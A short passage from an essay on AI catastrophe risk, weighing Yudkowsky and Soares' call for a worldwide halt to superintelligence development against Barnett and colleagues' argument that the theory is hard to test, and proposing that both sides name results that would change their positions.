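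A 5% chance of catastrophe would justify many precautions, and Barnett and colleagues' showing that the theory is hard to test doesn't show that the chance is lower than that. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and an untestable argument for a halt provides no way to tell when it should end. They could name the results that would persuade them to lift it, such as developers correctly predicting how several generations of models will behave in unfamiliar situations. Mechanize's founders, who are continuing their work, could also name the results that would persuade them to stop.
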